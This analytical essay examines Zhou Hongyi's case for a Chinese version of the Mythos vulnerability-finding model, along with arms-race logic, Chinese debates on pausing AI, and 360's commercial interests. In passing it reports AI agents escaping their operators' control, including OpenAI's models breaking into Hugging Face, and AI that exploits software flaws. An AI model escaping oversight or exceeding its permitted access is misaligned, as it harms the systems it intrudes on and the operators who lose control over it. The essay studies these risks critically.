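The argument from Mythos supports building defensive AI, but it does not obviously support building all AI faster. A government could fund vulnerability finders and automated defences while delaying, say, agents that run factories, and nothing in the premises of Zhou's newer argument would count against that policy.

Zhou's best reply is his account of how Mythos originated. He says Anthropic was trying to make a model that wrote and maintained code well, and that the ability to find flaws and write attack code emerged from this work. If so, a country that wants the defensive skill can't develop it separately and has to develop good general programming models first.

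In the same story, though, ordinary progress produced a weapon its makers had not set out to build. Faster development would bring more such surprises, and Zhou thinks they help attackers more than defenders. He compares the attacker's new position to sending drones that cost a few thousand dollars each against a defender whose missiles cost a hundred thousand or even a million. When the missiles run out, he said, three thousand drones are still in the sky. He hopes automated defence will lower the defender's costs. Until it does, his comparison supports giving defenders a head start, which is roughly what he praised the Americans for doing with Glasswing.

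He could still reply that China does not control the pace. If American models keep improving, slowing down at home would weaken the defenders without weakening the attackers. This is a serious point, but it only justifies keeping up with the threat, not getting ahead of it. It also assumes that no agreement could slow both sides.

### Does the argument change the meaning of *anquan*?

In September Zhou listed three threats: AI that finds flaws, AI that uses them to attack, and AI that breaks through the limits people set for it. The first two concern security against an enemy, while the third concerns safety, where the danger can come from a company's own agents. The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, which makes it easy to offer one remedy for all three.

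Faster development addresses some of these dangers better than others. A Chinese Mythos could help a bank repair its software before a foreign hacker got in. But it would do little to stop the bank's own agents from pursuing goals in harmful ways, which might happen more often as the bank used more agents. So even if a country without strong AI is insecure, more AI may not make people safer.

A good reply to this is that an agent that has escaped control attacks a network much as a hacker does. The intruder at Hugging Face in July turned out to be OpenAI's models, and better defences would have helped against them as they would have against a criminal. 360 says Tulongfeng has also found flaws in agent platforms. Repairing those flaws should make agents harder to hijack.

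For potential victims, then, the two meanings of *anquan* partly overlap, but they remain distinct for whoever builds and runs the agent. Strong defenses elsewhere limit the damage an escaped agent can do, but they do not make it follow its operators' wishes. For that problem Zhou relies on the guards and isolation described above, which a country could adopt without having a model to match Anthropic's.

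### Can every rival use the same argument?

Nothing in the argument is specific to China. By the same reasoning, Americans must stay ahead because Chinese AI might expose them, and Americans already say something like this. According to Huang, Amodei thinks the United States must widen its lead over China before it can risk slowing down. *Anthropic CEO呼吁放缓AI模型开发速度* (Zhao, 2026) reports that President Trump has said keeping the lead comes first and has shown no wish to add more guardrails.

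Huang calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An argument that leads every country to race may still be correct advice for each one alone, but it doesn't establish that the race makes them secure together. According to Huang, Altman proposes that China and the United States agree on common safety rules.

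The Chinese government has criticised the American version of this argument. In September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the view, attributed to Musk and others, that Chinese strength in AI could threaten American national security. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and malicious competition served nobody's interests (Cailian Press, *马斯克等人呼吁AI公司放缓前沿发展*, 2026). Guo was not talking about Zhou, but Zhou's speech about an American "cyber nuclear weapon" is also a threat narrative.

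Zhou's answer is compatible with both sides using this argument. Shen reports Zhou's claim that a domestic Mythos would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like the one that keeps nuclear states from attacking one another. On this view, both sides should have the weapon because each will then hesitate to use it.

Vulnerabilities make a poor deterrent, however. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows roughly what the other has. Zhou told his audience that a country can collect unknown flaws without its opponent learning which ones or how many it has found. A hidden flaw does little to deter an opponent, and revealing it lets the opponent fix it. Each side also has a reason to use a flaw before someone else finds and fixes it. A balance between governments also wouldn't deter an agent that had escaped its operators, and Zhou himself considers an attack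 of that kind certain to happen.

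## Do critics see a contradiction?

Nobody seems to have accused Zhou by name of contradicting himself, though he warns that AI will escape control and also urges China to keep developing it. He made both points at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently without anyone remarking on the combination. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the two views are consistent. A critic may have raised the matter on social media or in a subscriber newsletter, and much of the writing about Zhou is company publicity, written by people with no reason to look for a contradiction.

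Foreign coverage has mostly treated Zhou as a player in a contest between countries. Quartz (2026) wrote that his June speech presented Mythos as a strategic threat that Beijing had to answer, and quoted him as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". Readers who see the speech this way will hardly notice a contradiction, because fear of a rival's weapon is the usual reason for building one in an arms race.

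Existing criticism is about other things. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026), a briefing on technology policy, notes that he warned about Mythos and then "pitched his company's own solution". Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), analysts at the research firm Gartner, object to who can use that solution. In *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*, they write that 360 has opened its vulnerability finder only to an elite alliance of domestic partners, and that this leaves chief information officers in China in a "double exclusion" trap. They advise the officers to repair flaws faster and plan to isolate their local systems.

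Chinese scholars recognize that development and security can conflict. Jie Dalei of Peking University describes three kinds of relation between them in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, and mutual support is only the first. He is writing about national policy in general and does not discuss AI.

### Chinese views on pausing

The 2023 pause letter divided Chinese scientists. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it and explained why that May in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, *对话曾毅* (2023). He said that companies were all building large models but few talked about how to prevent the risks, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought a pause was necessary to deal with some of the risks first. Six months would not be long enough, in his view, but it would be much better than making no preparations.

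Zhou had written that it was too early to worry, but Zeng complained that developers had started too aggressively and before anyone was ready.

The two men also disagreed about the models. Zhou expected GPT-6 to GPT-8 to become conscious, yet he opposed the pause. Zeng supported it, though he told the newspaper that large models only look intelligent. He said they have no concept of "I", so they cannot put themselves in another person's place or understand feelings. Zeng based his case for the pause on what people could do with the technology, such as flooding society with false information or giving a tool responsibilities that only a person can bear, neither of which requires a conscious machine.

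Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, sided with Zhou. He told Global Times that nobody should call for a halt to technology because "human civilization should be able to move forward". This argument is weaker than Zhou's because it would apply equally to any technology, however dangerous, and the letter called for only a temporary halt.

Wenhui Daily also quoted people whose positions fell between these. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that cars had brakes before they sold in large numbers and that engineers were still adding airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was moving unusually fast but thought governments were responding in good time. China's internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared.

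The newspaper also reported the views of Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton said the risk was serious and fairly close, but that the idea of stopping AI development was too naive. Zhou also thinks that AI is dangerous and that a halt is unrealistic, but he goes further than Hinton did by claiming that a lack of development is itself the greatest danger.

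Zeng was still putting safety first in the interview that China Daily ran in February 2026. Weng (2025) makes a more technical case for caution in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, asks readers to imagine an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl and to design institutions that would prevent it. He proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that keep a single fault from becoming a disaster. He does not call for a pause, but a threshold could have a similar effect on a model whose developers had to wait until it met the standard.

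### The accelerator and the brake

By October 2026, Zhou was accusing American AI companies of speeding up AI development while calling for a slowdown. He made the accusation in his interview with TMTPost and attributed their behavior to competition with China. He said Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in use and market share, and the Americans responded by talking about AI that improves itself and then about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also accused them of lowering the bar for AGI from an AI as brilliant as Einstein to one that can roughly outdo an ordinary person when it works as an agent.

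Safety incidents then became a way for companies to prove they had reached AGI. Zhou joked that any firm whose model had not escaped control or done a bit of hacking would be embarrassed to claim AGI. He thought the companies were partly seeking publicity, though he accepted that their announcements also showed real progress.

He also said the leading companies had a political purpose in asking Washington for strict rules. They hoped to keep later entrants from catching up, he said, much as the nuclear powers were eager to push non-proliferation. He said they also wanted harsher sanctions on China, which would slow its open-source models. In his account, the plan was opposed by President Trump and by Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all sides.

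Some of this is plausible, since a rich company can meet costly safety rules more easily than a new one can. But Zhou gave TMTPost no evidence of anyone's motives, and the best-known incident of the year does not fit his theory of publicity very well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Zhou did not treat it as an advertisement at the time. According to ifeng Technology's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026), he said the risks from agents were ten times as serious as those from models.

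His comparison with the nuclear club has problems too. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025) warns that people who liken AI to nuclear technology tend to overlook differences in how the two work and how their effects spread. It adds that a Cold War picture of two rival powers leaves out everyone else. Both warnings apply equally to the American talk of proliferation that Zhou mocks and to his own description of Mythos as a "cyber nuclear weapon".

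There is also a more charitable explanation for why a company would speed up AI development while calling for restraint. A company in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals may sincerely want rules that bind them all, and still keep developing AI until those rules exist. It might still be acting badly, but it would not necessarily be lying about the danger.

### The "Star Wars 2.0" view

Some Chinese commentators are more suspicious of the Americans than Zhou is. In the same interview with TMTPost, he described a view in China that people should ignore AI safety and press on because it is an American trick, a "Star Wars 2.0". Star Wars was President Reagan's missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which many people believe helped exhaust the Soviet Union by drawing it into a costly competition. Zhou also mentioned a more extreme version of this view, in which American companies have spent more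 than they can earn back and are using safety as a scapegoat.

Zhou said the view had some merit but was one-sided. He agreed that the Americans had ulterior motives, but said that loss of control and the safety problem were not lies, even if many of the details were less mysterious than the companies made them sound. He said outsiders had to work from news reports, papers and their own experiments, and should follow the old military rule of overestimating the enemy rather than underestimating him.

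This reply is sensible because it separates a speaker's motives from whether the claim is true. An American executive may exaggerate the danger of AI to win sanctions against China, and AI may still be dangerous.

The Star Wars comparison is also a strange choice for people who want China to press on. If the Soviet Union fell into a trap, it was by trying to match an expensive American programme, not by being too careful. The comparison would be more worrying for Zhou, who wants China to respond to Mythos by building an equivalent. He could reply that 360 avoids the most expensive part of the competition by using existing models, and that Mythos already finds real flaws, whereas Reagan's shield never worked as planned.

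### Does the accelerator charge apply to Zhou?

Zhou pushes AI development at least as hard as the people he criticises, but he does not ask for it to be slowed. He rejected the 2023 pause and has since asked the government for regulation that lets development continue. In March 2024 he submitted a CPPCC proposal to regulate AI security, and in May 2025, as Gu reported, he wanted regulators to leave enough room for innovation. In April 2026 he said that security agents could help AI develop on condition that it stayed under control, as Huanqiu reported in *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026).

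Zhou can fairly say that he is not guilty of the hypocrisy he sees in the Americans, because he does not tell other companies to slow down while speeding up himself. But this defence does not explain why someone who considers loss of control certain would not want development to slow down.

Zhou has come close to wanting a pause at least once, with OpenClaw. During the craze for the agent, nicknamed the "lobster", in early 2026, 360 launched a "Security Lobster". By June, Zhou was telling reporters that such agents were too unpredictable for a company's network, according to the Beijing News's *周鸿祎不再做"安全龙虾"了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026). He turned instead to building a Chinese version of Mythos. He had held back a type of AI from a particular use because of the risk. Zeng's argument for a pause is similar, but applies to the whole industry.

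Zhou also says the leading American companies want to shut others out. This criticism is harder for him to avoid himself, because Chen and colleagues complain that 360's alliance shuts out most companies in China. The risk of misuse is a good reason for the restriction, but Anthropic can give the same reason for restricting Mythos.

### The commercial objection

360, the company Zhou founded, sells a remedy for the danger he describes, and he promotes it as a political adviser as well as a businessman. The Chinese edition of Global Times reported in *智能体或改变网络安全格局* (2026) that around the annual political meetings in March 2026, he was focusing on the large-scale use of security agents and on a public service platform for agents.

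Zhou himself has raised this sort of objection against others. In September 2026 he posted a video on Sina and asked in its title why the richest companies shout loudest that "AI is unsafe". His own company, 360, also makes money. It returned to profit in 2025, with revenue of about 8.7 billion yuan, up 9 percent from the year before, according to the technology news site DoNews.

A financial interest does not make a warning false, as Zhou's own reply to the "Star Wars 2.0" view shows. People who study a danger closely often work for companies that sell protection against it. Zhou is one example in China, and Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI is another. RealAI grew out of Tsinghua University and looks for weaknesses in large models. In 2023 Wenhui Daily quoted Zhang's warning that the models were easy to deceive. RealAI had evidence for this, having made Meta's image-segmentation model fail by adding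 a small number of deliberately misleading examples.

Zhou's interests are also more mixed than the objection suggests. Shares in American cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Mythos first appeared, as Caijing noted, because AI that finds flaws cheaply threatens their business, and it threatens 360's too. Wang reports in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that Zhou told the June conference that "strangers" from outside the industry, rather than competitors, would probably kill companies like his in the end. Admitting that the industry's old products no longer work goes against his interests to some extent, although he did so while launching new ones.

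360's claims are best checked one at a time, and its record in March 2026 gives reasons for both doubt and trust. That month the private key for Security Lobster's web addresses leaked, an embarrassing failure for a company that sells security. A server uses such a key to prove its identity, so anyone who has it may be able to impersonate the service and intercept users' traffic. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the leaked key matched the certificate. DoNews reported that 360 had blamed a mistake in releasing the product and had revoked the certificate. Five days later, it reported that OpenClaw's creator had written back to 360 to confirm a serious flaw the company had found in OpenClaw, which could crash the system.

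Outsiders can check a leaked key or a software flaw, but they cannot check 360's safety tests of agents until the company publishes them.
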